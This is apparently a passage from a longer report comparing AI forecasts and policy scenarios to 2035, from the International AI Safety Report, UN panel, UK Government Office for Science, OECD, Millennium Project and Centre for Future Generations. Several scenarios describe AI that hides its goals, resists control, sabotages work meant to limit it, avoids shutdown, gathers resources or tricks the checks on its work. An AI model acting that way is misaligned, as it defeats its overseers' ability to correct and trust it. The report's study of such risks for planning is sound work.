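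Bengio described the range of possibilities more explicitly to reporters. He said some researchers believed AI had reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of one but could not rule out that companies' progress would stall the next month. Others expected exponential growth to continue, or AI systems to design ever better successors, which some people in the companies thought might be only 18 months to two years away. Bengio called himself agnostic. He argued that governments need decisions that hold up in all of these cases, and that they are unprepared for the fast ones. This is consistent with his support for the 2025 panel's wording, "might well".

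### The Safety Report's projections to 2030

The Safety Report, by Bengio and his co-authors, is more specific about the next few years. It covers "general-purpose AI", which means models, including today's chatbots, that can do a wide variety of tasks. It uses four OECD scenarios for what might follow, ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. The report calls all four plausible and finds little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

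Much of the chapter on 2030 concerns the resources behind AI progress. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues found that chips and energy could probably support this growth until 2030. They were less sure that funding would keep pace. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million, and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

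The chapter gives two different totals for this growth. The summary says training compute will rise 125-fold by 2030, which matches three years of fivefold growth (5³), while the main text says it will rise about 3,000-fold if the trend continues, which matches five years (5⁵). The totals may reflect different starting points or different assumptions about how long the trend can last, but the chapter does not reconcile them.

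The pace at which methods improve is also uncertain. According to the report, developers get two to six times as much out of the same computing power each year as they did the year before. Over four years, that compounds to a gain of between 16 and almost 1,300 times. A government could not tell from this range how soon a cap on training compute would be out of date.

For software tasks, the report started from a time horizon of about 30 minutes at 80% success, doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. AI has improved faster than projected. The time horizon would have taken a year and a half to grow from 30 minutes to three hours, but METR put Mythos's at just over three hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out. The report missed the recent acceleration because it used evidence published before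 December 2025 and a growth rate averaged over six years.

A forecast about mathematics was further off. The report quotes experts who saw an even chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, an unpublished set of mathematics problems, by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath's three main levels, which include much harder problems, was already 88%. These misses show how quickly a careful synthesis can go out of date while dozens of people are reviewing it, but they do not show when general AI will arrive, because both concern work that a program can check.

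### Where the experts in the Safety Report disagree

The Safety Report is most useful for showing where experts disagree. They differed over whether the skills that models learn in mathematics and programming carry over to fields such as law, how far anyone can predict sudden jumps in ability, and whether businesses will adopt AI as quickly as it improves. The Safety Report concluded that current systems were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Experts' views on the future likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

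In a pilot study on the automation of AI research, forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress, as much as from 2018 to 2024, would soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts put it at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Many forecasters evidently thought that even very capable AI systems doing research would be slowed by other limits, such as slow experiments. The question was about a threefold speed-up, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twofold, so the outcome is still open.

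The two percentages are more useful to a government than a statement that automation "may accelerate" progress, which is probably all an agreed text would have included. Even the lower one justifies some preparation, but neither supports treating an explosion in AI progress as the expected case.

### Whether general AI belongs in a UN assessment

According to one of Glenn's slides from May 2026, Bengio regretted that the UN scientific panel has no AGI working group and described its members as "much more worried about current harms" and about inequality, human rights, the environment and the concentration of power. He reportedly said that these subjects matter too, but that ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry resisted anything more hypothetical. He also reportedly said that the report would mention deception by AI but not its plausible consequence, loss of control.

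This is Glenn's account of a colleague's words, and Glenn was campaigning for such a working group. In his public statements at the launch, Bengio warned at length about AI that improves itself but did not discuss a working group or criticise other members. The slide's prediction was also partly wrong. The preliminary report, published in July, left out AGI but stated that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems receive more freedom to act, and that reliable methods of keeping control are lacking. Either the members changed their minds during the negotiations or the remark had overstated their resistance.

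There are good reasons to put present harms first. The panel's task is to assess existing research, and researchers have already studied these harms. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides, an error that could kill a patient. A health ministry can act on that finding now, but it can do very little about a training run in California, and experts don't agree on what would count as AGI. Bengio defended the panel's refusal to make recommendations by arguing that truth suffers when people mix it with their preferences, and some members may have felt the same about mixing evidence with conjecture.

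The argument for including general AI is that a panel that waits for evidence of harm will report too late. The 2025 panel argued that earlier UN initiatives had dealt with existing forms of AI, that setting up international institutions takes years and that some effects of AGI might be impossible to undo. The scientific panel accepted this reasoning in general terms, but did not apply it to AGI by name. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it only when acting no longer helps.

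At the launch, Bengio argued that the two sets of concerns depend on each other. If AI soon levels off, he said, other countries will catch up and the gap between rich and poor will matter less. If it keeps growing exponentially, the gap will probably widen, along with differences in economic and military power. Members who care mainly about inequality therefore have a reason to ask how far AI will advance.

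He made a similar claim about jobs, saying that economists usually disagree because they picture AI's future differently. A survey cited by his own panel suggests otherwise. In it, economists, AI researchers and superforecasters estimated productivity growth in the United States. Assuming faster AI progress raised the economists' median forecast for 2030 from 1.2% a year to nearly 2%, but most of the disagreement remained when everyone assumed the same rate of progress. The remaining disagreement was about how workplaces and labour markets would absorb AI, which researchers can study without settling when AGI will arrive.

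For now, governments get information on the two subjects from different sources. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN panel. This avoids duplication, but only the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and must report to a meeting open to all member states. A government that relies on the UN panel's report alone will read a good deal about AI agents escaping control and almost nothing about general AI.

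## Government scenarios for AI in 2030

Governments have to plan before experts agree on when general AI will arrive. A retraining scheme for accountants or a new hospital computer system takes years to set up, and AI may be far more capable by the time it is ready. Scenarios let officials check how a plan would fare if AI advanced slowly, steadily or very fast. The British government's first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), came from the Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice. The office wrote it in a hurry for the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and published it in April 2025.

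### From five uncertainties to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments took part in workshops and reviews. The project began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself and whether chips would run short. The office grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which are very important and very hard to predict, and described two extremes for each in 2030.

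| Critical uncertainty | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI answers requests under human supervision | Early AGI improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Ownership and access | A few big companies control the leading models | Start-ups and open-source developers run their own |
| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | Safety measures lag, and AI runs some critical systems anyway |
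| Use | Businesses develop few attractive products | AI is part of many daily routines |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Choosing one extreme from each row gives 2⁵, or 32, possible futures. The office reduced that number using morphological analysis, which here means checking whether the outcomes in each of the 40 pairs from different rows could occur together. Any future containing an incompatible pair can be ruled out.

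Unsafe AI that everybody uses, for example, looks incoherent. The experts thought the public and businesses would be unlikely to trust systems with safety problems, so low safety fitted best with low use. Rejecting the pair of low safety and high use removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties have two possible outcomes each. The office removed the least coherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were varied and interesting enough to be useful.

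This kind of test is only as reliable as its assumptions. Low safety rules out high use only if people can tell that a system is unsafe. When the office revised its scenarios in 2026, it included one in which dangerous AI is very widely used because the system hides its aims and countries are racing to adopt it.

The experts' views on what fitted together were also not binding. They expected the most capable AI to belong to big companies, yet one of the five chosen scenarios gives it to open-source developers:

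- In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, which criminals and terrorists can use too.
- In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, companies replace staff with capable narrow AI.
- In *AI "Wild West"*, many moderately capable systems are in circulation, some of them made for crime.
- In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, one system may have become so general that nobody can test it for every use.
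- In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slow and investors lose interest.

None of the five scenarios includes any new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each one and see what it changes. Most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action, so the office left out any largely pleasant future. These omissions make the set useful for finding weaknesses in a plan but poor as a forecast, since governments will do something before 2030.

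### What 32 members of the public thought

The research company Thinks discussed the scenarios with 32 people in three places. It chose them for their varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each attended one workshop in person and another online.

The participants liked *AI Disappoints* best. One said that the other scenarios were gloomier and that in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They saw wasted money as its main drawback. They regarded the job losses in *AI Disrupts the Workforce* as inevitable, and some felt that *Unpredictable Advanced AI* was already starting to happen. They disagreed about whether AI would disappoint. Some remembered earlier technologies that had not lived up to the hype, while others thought society would keep pushing for the next big thing.

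They put safety above capability and widespread use, and saw limits on AI as a way to make it safer. They could imagine faster medical research, but found most benefits harder to picture than the risks. They wanted the government to regulate AI, protect jobs and make sure people who lost theirs could retrain.

A group of 32 is too small to show what share of the public holds any of these views. The scenarios also emphasised risks by design, as the organisers told participants, though participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before seeing them. The exercise is better evidence that the participants' values differed from the office's, since they would have chosen the future that the office had named a disappointment.

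### Three speeds of progress in the 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, with help from the government's AI Security Institute. The report has six critical uncertainties because reviewers had pointed out that how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces are separate questions. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 (5⁶) combinations, so the five new scenarios cover only a few of them.

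The office sorts them into three trajectories, according to whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It beats experts at tasks where a computer can check the result, writes nearly all code and finishes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. At other clearly defined work, it is about as good as a competent assistant. People are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended problems, and AI retains little of what it learns on the job. Possible causes of the slowdown include a shortage of computing power, limits to current model designs and a lack of good data on specialised work.

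If progress continues, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It works for the equivalent of a month or longer with only general direction, and makes so few errors that people trust it. Larger models, more efficient algorithms and better software around the models produce this without any fundamentally new design. AI also does much of the work of AI research, but with diminishing returns, because computing power and good data are scarce.

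If progress takes off, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards. They learn continuously and can pursue a goal for any length of time. This happens because AI automates AI research, so each generation helps to build a better one sooner. This feedback loop is the main difference between the second and third trajectories, and which one occurs depends largely on whether shortages of computing power and data can hold the loop back.

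The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. Both of the faster trajectories reach AGI by 2030 under that definition, but only the third comes close under the LEAP survey's much stricter one. The office advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, since it has no agreed precise definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it.

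General AI could still arrive after 2030 if progress is slow. In that case, the office expects developers to look for new model designs, and a sudden breakthrough could then surprise institutions that had stopped preparing.

"Continued" progress is ambiguous because the office gives two different versions of the current trend. Its introduction dates GPT-4's four-minute time horizon, as measured by METR, to March 2024 instead of March 2023. Growth from there to 12 hours by February 2026 would mean a doubling about every three months. Its evidence annex cites a doubling about every seven months. Progress that continued the first trend would be a large acceleration of the second.

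### Five scenarios for 2030

| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

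The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. Slow Burn's score for access is 3 in the scenario itself but 2 in the annex on changes since the first set.

In *Slow Burn*, a fall in AI share prices in 2028 drives some start-ups out of business. Firms use AI widely but don't let it do much unsupervised, partly because of legal liability and public opposition. The office compares the pace to the spread of electricity in the early 20th century. AI is equally capable in *Open Frontier*, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best. Businesses adopt them as quickly as the early internet spread, and the economy grows considerably. Criminals benefit as well, and operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid shutdown.

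The next two scenarios also assume equally capable AI. In *Augmented Growth*, dangerous incidents have led developers to make AI much safer, and allied countries have agreed on standards. Laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so firms produce more without cutting many jobs, and unemployment stays stable. In *Transformation Economy*, two American companies supply the AI that most people use, and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. Firms automate whatever work can be done remotely. Only half of the people they replace find new work, unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

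A labour ministry would probably get the most use from the set by comparing these two scenarios. The comparison shows that the number of people who lose their jobs depends on the price of computing power, the law and whether businesses want more output or fewer staff, as well as on when AI matches an average person.

In *Take-Off*, the leading American companies have partnered with their government, China has nationalised its AI industry, and both sides neglect safety to stay ahead. The most advanced system developed hidden goals during training. It resists control, sabotages work that might limit it and already runs critical systems. The people who nominally supervise it approve recommendations they barely understand. The economy grows rapidly, but unemployment is higher than in a recession.

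Officials can use these scenarios to test a plan. For example, a department might want inspectors to examine every advanced model before its release. This might work in *Transformation Economy*, where inspectors would mainly deal with two companies, although both are abroad. It would fail in *Open Frontier*, because anyone can alter a model after downloading it. The department would know that its plan depends on how concentrated the industry remains, and could watch for signs of change.

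### How the official view changed in three years

The lower end of the range has moved furthest. In the low extreme set in 2023, AI in 2030 would still only answer requests while a person watched. By June 2026 companies were selling agents that carried out long tasks alone, which ruled out that extreme four years before 2030. The office renamed the *AI Disappoints* scenario *Slow Burn* because AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and because developers could keep finding new uses for existing models even if those models stopped improving.

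The scenario with the most capable AI also changed. In 2023 the office treated superintelligence arising from repeated self-improvement as a "wildcard", possible by 2030 but not likely. Self-improving AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything is now one of the five main scenarios, *Take-Off*. It replaces *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, in which AI scored 4 for safety. In *Take-Off* the score is 1, partly because the office merged the earlier scenario with *Unpredictable Advanced AI*.

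*AI Disrupts the Workforce* attributed job losses to capable narrow systems that firms used to automate work, while its successor, *Transformation Economy*, attributes them to general systems that do most of a remote worker's job. The office also raised the scenario's score for use from 3 to 5, because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it.

The scores from the two sets are not comparable, however, because a given score now represents greater capability. *AI "Wild West"* scored 3 for capability, while its successor, *Open Frontier*, scores 1 even though AI writes nearly all code in that scenario. The office lowered the score to show that progress had slowed.

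The office added *Augmented Growth*, an entirely new scenario, to balance risks with opportunities. Its inclusion makes the set less gloomy but is not evidence that a good outcome has become more likely.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, looked more narrowly at what AI might be able to do. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) combines expert interviews, published research and extrapolated trends, using evidence up to October 2025. Its four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

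Nine indicators describe AI in each scenario: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (judging one's own reasoning), memory and learning, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and level 5 matches human performance. The leading systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

Each scenario is therefore a profile of nine scores, which suits a technology that improves unevenly. Each of the four scenarios has two variants with different profiles. The variants of Progress Continues, for instance, are Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, while those of Progress Accelerates are AGI and superintelligence. The indicators are less useful for Progress Accelerates because their scale ends at human level, so they can't show how far an AI system exceeds it.

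Hobbs and colleagues give reasons to take each path seriously. Progress could stall because the link between larger models and better performance is a pattern in past data, not a law of nature. Some experts think current models mostly memorise and fill in gaps. If so, the models may reach a limit that only an invention as important as the transformer could overcome. Other researchers dispute this and have found signs of abstract reasoning inside the models. Progress could slow if researchers have already made the easiest improvements, or if reinforcement learning works well only for problems whose answers a computer can check.

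AI progress could continue because its inputs can keep growing. By 2030, developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, the computing power needed would fall 64-fold over four years. But developers need investors who expect a return to fund such large training runs.

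AI that helps to develop AI could accelerate progress, though the evidence was mixed when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. In one set of randomised trials, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. In another trial, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them faster.

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted agreed. This doesn't mean there is good reason to expect each one, and the arguments for the four are not equally strong. A stall requires several sources of progress to fail at about the same time, while slower progress requires only that some of them weaken.

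The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures had done some of the groundwork for the 2026 paper. According to the OECD (2024), its members had described futures they wanted and futures they feared, explored scenarios that might lead to each and answered a survey. OECD staff drafted the paper, and the group and nine national delegations, including the British one, commented on it. A small team therefore wrote the scenarios and many people reviewed them, whereas experts voted on the British scenarios of 2023.

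### Comparing the two ranges

| Progress by 2030 | OECD: work AI can do | UK: work AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results | No such scenario |
| Slowed | Clearly defined tasks of hours or days | Tasks of days where a computer can check the result |
| Continued | Many professional digital tasks of about a month | Tasks of a month or longer, and most remote work |
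| Fastest | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The two ranges have similar upper ends but different lower ones. The OECD's range starts with AI in 2030 that is about as capable as in 2025, while the British range starts with AI clearly better than that of mid-2026. This may be partly because the OECD stopped collecting evidence in October 2025, before the faster progress of the following months.

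The British and OECD scenarios also differ on whether present trends lead to general AI by 2030. The British scenarios imply that they do, since their version of continued progress has AI that improves from experience and matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. The OECD's suggest that they don't, since AI in Progress Continues still has trouble learning from experience and coping with unfamiliar situations.

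The second team evidently built on the first team's work, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, is listed among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British update, and people from the AI Security Institute contributed to both. The descriptions of robots in the fastest case are identical in places, including the phrase "dynamic real-world environments".

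### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Neither set of scenarios includes estimates of how likely each one is. Hobbs and colleagues explain that AI's future is too uncertain to assign probabilities, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict how fast AI will develop. The Government Office for Science argues that under "deep uncertainty" people don't even know the range of possible outcomes, so neither more data nor calculation can resolve the uncertainty.

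There are also practical reasons not to assign probabilities to the British scenarios. They overlap, and the world could move from one to another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to come true exactly, even if its main idea is probable. Officials can do some useful planning without probabilities by looking for actions that help in every scenario. In 2023 the office identified three: reducing bias in AI, teaching more people to use it safely and strengthening international cooperation.

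Many policies help in some futures and waste money in others. To judge these policies, governments need probabilities as well as a list of plausible scenarios. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £4 billion of losses if AI displaced workers on a large scale, but achieve nothing otherwise. It is worth its cost if the probability of mass displacement is above 25%. A scenario described as "plausible" could have a probability of 5% or 60%, so the treasury can't use that description to decide whether to fund the programme.

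Without probabilities, readers may also give unlikely scenarios as much weight as likely ones. AI matches people at most cognitive tasks in three of the five British scenarios, while AGI appears in one of the OECD's four. Someone who counted scenarios would put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 60% using the British set and 25% using the OECD's, but both figures depend only on how each group divided possible futures into scenarios.

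Building or using scenarios also requires judging how likely different outcomes are. The office did this when it removed implausible combinations and called superintelligence unlikely. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care did it when it adapted the 2026 set by assuming high capability and testing its policies only against *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the question was how the health system would use it. In effect, the department gave slow progress a probability of zero. If AI then needed more supervision than expected, a hospital plan that had passed all three tests might still provide too few staff.

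Defenders of the practice may argue that a single number would look more precise than it is, and that officials might prepare only for the most likely future. The retraining example shows how to limit that danger. The treasury only needs to know whether the probability is above 25%, so a range of 30 to 60% would justify the programme. If the range were 10 to 60%, ministers would at least know that their decision depended on a disagreement among experts.

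Probabilities would therefore make sense for the three levels of capability but not for the five stories. Forecasters can estimate the chance that AI will match an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030, but they can't say much about the chance that this will happen alongside a particular American industrial policy and a particular level of unemployment.

### The slow scenarios in late 2026

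The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario assumed that AI would begin to hit fundamental limits after 2025, but it did not. By November 2026 the leading models' time horizon had grown to about a working week. Progress could still stall in 2027 or later, but at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

In the two slower British scenarios, the level of capability is no longer consistent with the timing of the slowdown. Both have AI doing software tasks of several days by 2030, which the best models could already do at least half the time in late 2026, yet progress slows only after 2028. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, it would grow from a week to a month by early 2028. AI would then have reached the software ability of the middle trajectory before the slow trajectory had begun to slow. The office could fix this by starting the slowdown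 sooner or by raising the level of capability.

This argument applies mainly to software and other work that a computer can check. In the slow trajectory, people also remain better than AI at open-ended problems, and in late 2026 they were still better at at least some of them. For example, models failed to design useful evaluations for METR. If the middle trajectory is right, AI will match an average person at most open-ended work within about four years, but a longer time horizon in programming is only indirect evidence that this will happen.

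Fast progress in 2026 also doesn't protect developers from the shocks that cause the slowdown in these scenarios. *Slow Burn* has a market correction, and *Open Frontier* has a conflict in East Asia that interrupts the supply of chips. Investors' confidence has become more important as spending has grown, and the most advanced chips still come overwhelmingly from Taiwan. If a department dropped both scenarios because AI had improved quickly, it would stop preparing for two shocks that better AI does little to prevent.

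Slow adoption is the part of *Slow Burn* most likely to last. The office acknowledges that adoption of very capable AI could be low if access were restricted or if laws, organisations and public attitudes hindered it. None of its five scenarios shows this, because every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. A sixth could show AI that can assess a benefits claim as well as an experienced official, while the law still requires a person to make each decision and the backlog remains almost as long as before.

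## Scenarios and role-playing exercises from independent groups

The British government left its own future policies out of its scenarios. Groups outside government are freer to write about what governments might do, including their mistakes. Some groups have people play presidents and chief executives and watch what they decide, instead of writing a plot.

### Five authors on governing AGI to 2035

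For the third phase of The Millennium Project's study, Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn each wrote a scenario of how AGI governance might develop by 2035, with outcomes ranging from failure to success. They had first drafts by July 2024, according to The Millennium Project (2024), and the drafts later went through peer review. The scenarios form the third part of The Millennium Project's report *Future AI* (2026), after the interviews and the governance proposals.

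The British office arranged its futures by causes, such as how capable AI becomes and who has access to it, rather than by how desirable they are on a range from failure to success. Causes are more useful to an official, who needs to know what made an outcome good and whether a government could bring it about.

This is also the least participatory phase of the study, because only five people wrote the stories. All five have ties to the project. Glenn runs it, Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro chair or co-chair national nodes, and Goertzel was one of the experts in the first phase. Everyone else could influence the stories only through the arguments and ratings they had already given, or as reviewers.

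The interviews probably shaped the first drafts more than the survey did. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, Wood (2025) recalls helping to write the 22 questions and conducting some of the interviews, so he knew the experts' worries firsthand. The survey closed at the end of 2023, but the project was still preparing its report on the results when it announced the drafts. The writers then had two years to take the ratings into account.

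### A world that ignores its warnings

Wood's *Dateline* (2024), a scenario published on his blog in June 2024, describes a future in which attempts to govern AI fail. Humanity is extinct, and the narrator is an isolated AI with a failing power supply. The scenario is probably an early version of Wood's contribution, since it appeared a month before the project announced the drafts and looks back from 1 January 2036.

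The story begins with real events. In 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that locked as many as 300,000 computers in 150 countries and behaved in ways its makers had not expected. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed at least 13 people with poison gas in 1995, also had samples of Ebola and anthrax but lacked the skill to use them. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after faulty sensors led the software to force their noses down. Boeing had skipped retraining the pilots to sell the aircraft sooner.

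The invented part starts with fake videos that help selfish politicians win elections. In 2028 a group opposed to modern technology removes the safeguards from an AI model and uses it to design a virus. Some of its members warn journalists, who don't believe them, and nearly a billion people die within three months. Even dictators then ask AI safety experts for advice but dislike the answers. A stronger European AI law remains unused. New religions form around AI systems that believers take for God.

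Wood summarises the danger as "Adverse motivation + Technology + Knowledge + Vulnerability = Catastrophe". Multiplication would express the idea better than addition, because the lack of one factor, knowledge, was enough to prevent Aum Shinrikyo from causing a much larger disaster. This matters because AI could supply that knowledge to a group that already has the other factors. Some details are far less believable. Wood's virus, for example, seems to kill only people who have recently used a smartwatch, and it is hard to see how a virus could detect that.

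In Wood's scenario, governments ignore one warning after another because the politicians who win power through deception later reject expert advice. Early failures would therefore make later ones more likely, so the scenario's plausibility depends largely on the elections.

An earlier set of stories shows how much a scenario depends on its author. In *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (Wood, 2024), published that February, the same group attacks in 2027, and a second virus kills everyone in 2028. Four months later, Wood had moved the first attack back a year and let humanity survive it. The world had not changed enough in those months to explain a difference of several years in the date of extinction.

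Another of the February stories, *Blindsided*, is more useful for judging the proposals in The Millennium Project's survey. The US, China and many other countries create an agency that licenses advanced AI models and controls access to the chips. The agency also secretly tries to build AGI before any outsider can. Spies leak its designs to rival projects, which get ahead by skipping safety checks. The agency bombs the suspected sites with nuclear weapons and reduces its own safety checks, but the rival projects continue. Several survey participants worried about countries that stayed outside a treaty. Wood adds the possibility that the regulator joins the race because it fears those countries.

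In a third story, campaigners who want more attention for AI's present harms unintentionally help developers who oppose any regulation of AGI. According to Glenn, members of the UN scientific panel later disagreed in a similar way about which harms to put first. Wood's story is one-sided, since present harms are real and a government can investigate both them and the risks of AGI.

Wood hoped his scenario would help prevent the events it described, and it was not his forecast. In August 2025 he roughly guessed that there was about a two-thirds chance that the world would pause its rush towards AGI. One person who replied online put the chance at 1%. By then Wood considered a pause more urgent than working out how to govern AGI as it arrives, so his views had changed while the scenarios were still in progress.

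### What national workshops added to an earlier study

The Millennium Project had involved many more people in its previous scenario study, Work/Technology 2050. It produced three detailed stories about the future of work: one with mixed outcomes, one of political and economic turmoil, and one in which people no longer need jobs. Glenn calls the last the self-actualization economy. In a contribution to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in the US, he hoped that the change would have begun by 2040 and that people would no longer depend on employment for income or self-respect.

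The project then took the scenarios to 29 national workshops, where participants proposed actions to address the problems the scenarios described. It condensed the proposals to 90 actions and asked an international panel to assess them, according to The Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*. The actions fell into five groups: those for governments, business and labour, education, the arts and media, and scientists and engineers.

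The workshops turned stories into actions that particular people could take. They also let people who had not written the stories look for gaps in them. For example, an author may assume that a government can simply pay everyone a basic income, while someone from a country where few people have bank accounts will ask how the money would reach recipients.

In the AGI study, by contrast, participants rated rules and institutions in 2023, before anyone had written the scenarios. One person may have imagined a UN agency in a world of friendly governments while another imagined it in an arms race, yet their ratings went into the same percentage. In a workshop on the finished scenarios, both people could assess how the agency would perform in each world.

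The Millennium Project opened another Real-Time Delphi in autumn 2026, on how AGI could strengthen social coherence by 2035 rather than weaken it. Wood (2026), in *AGI and Social Coherence*, reports that Bruce Lloyd, a long-time supporter of the project, suggested that the best AI systems should also take part. Lloyd had already compiled answers from ten models. The models might contribute good ideas, but ten models that learned from much the same text are likely to share more errors than ten people from different countries.

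### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, based its scenarios on two questions. One is whether AI that automates AI research drives rapid progress towards general-purpose agents, or progress is gradual and produces narrower systems. The other is whether one dominant developer builds advanced AI or many competitors do. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five core scenarios, each with two endings.

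In *Plateau*, developers run short of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the programs that check their work. One company gambles on a final, enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains. AI share prices collapse, but people keep using existing tools and have time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, and another company soon releases a comparable model, with safeguards against misuse, for anyone to download. Researchers remove the safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use the altered models to attack small firms, shops and local governments.

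The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* explains why governments don't prevent this. European officials value downloadable models because public services can run them without sending private data to a foreign company. They see no reason to restrict something so useful until the attacks begin, and by then nobody can recall the files. AI companies with closed models later sell protection to the victims. A list of separate risks would probably not have shown how hospital budgets, data protection and ransomware are connected.

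In *Big AI*, by contrast, deepfake scandals lead the US to restrict open models in 2027, and a few companies come to control the market. Their agents are very useful but still need human supervision. In one ending, rapid growth leaves many workers behind, and in the other, the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. Together, the two core scenarios pose a dilemma for officials, because restricting open models reduces the danger in one scenario but increases the danger in the other.

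Progress is fast in the remaining three scenarios. In *Diplomacy*, a serious AI incident slows development, and countries then either continue it under strict control or drift back into competition. *Arms Race* is about rivalry between the US and China, and *Takeoff* ends in superintelligence.

### What makes progress fast or gradual

Computing power grows in all five scenarios, though at different rates. The Centre for Future Generations gives each scenario a starting rate of growth for the largest training run and a factor by which growth slows each year. Suppose the run grows *g*-fold in the first year and each later year's growth factor is *d* times the previous one. Over four years it then grows by

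*g* × *gd* × *gd*² × *gd*³ = *g*⁴*d*⁶

This gives the following totals, before any adjustment for events such as a war.

| Scenario | Progress | First-year growth (*g*) | Yearly slowdown (*d*) | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | 2.5-fold | 0.7 | About 5-fold |
| Big AI | Gradual | 3-fold | 0.8 | About 21-fold |
| Diplomacy | Fast | 3.25-fold | 0.85 | About 42-fold |
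| Arms Race | Fast | 3.25-fold | 0.875 | About 50-fold |
| Takeoff | Fast | 3.5-fold | 0.9 | About 80-fold |

The main cause of fast progress, however, is the automation of AI research. The think tank counts AI research as automated once AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. It tracks progress towards this on RE-Bench, a METR test of seven machine-learning research tasks on which 0 is the score of the starting solution and 1 that of a strong human-made one. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The score typically rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. At those rates, AI would reach 1.5, the score after which *Takeoff* accelerates sharply, in 7.5 to 15 years in the gradual scenarios and three to four years in the fast ones. The think tank intends these numbers as illustrations, and the comparison between scenarios matters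 more than any single value.

By late 2026, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, partly because of AI. This is less than a threefold speed-up but much closer to the fast scenarios than to *Plateau*, in which progress levels off and investors withdraw by the end of 2026.

### How the ten endings took shape

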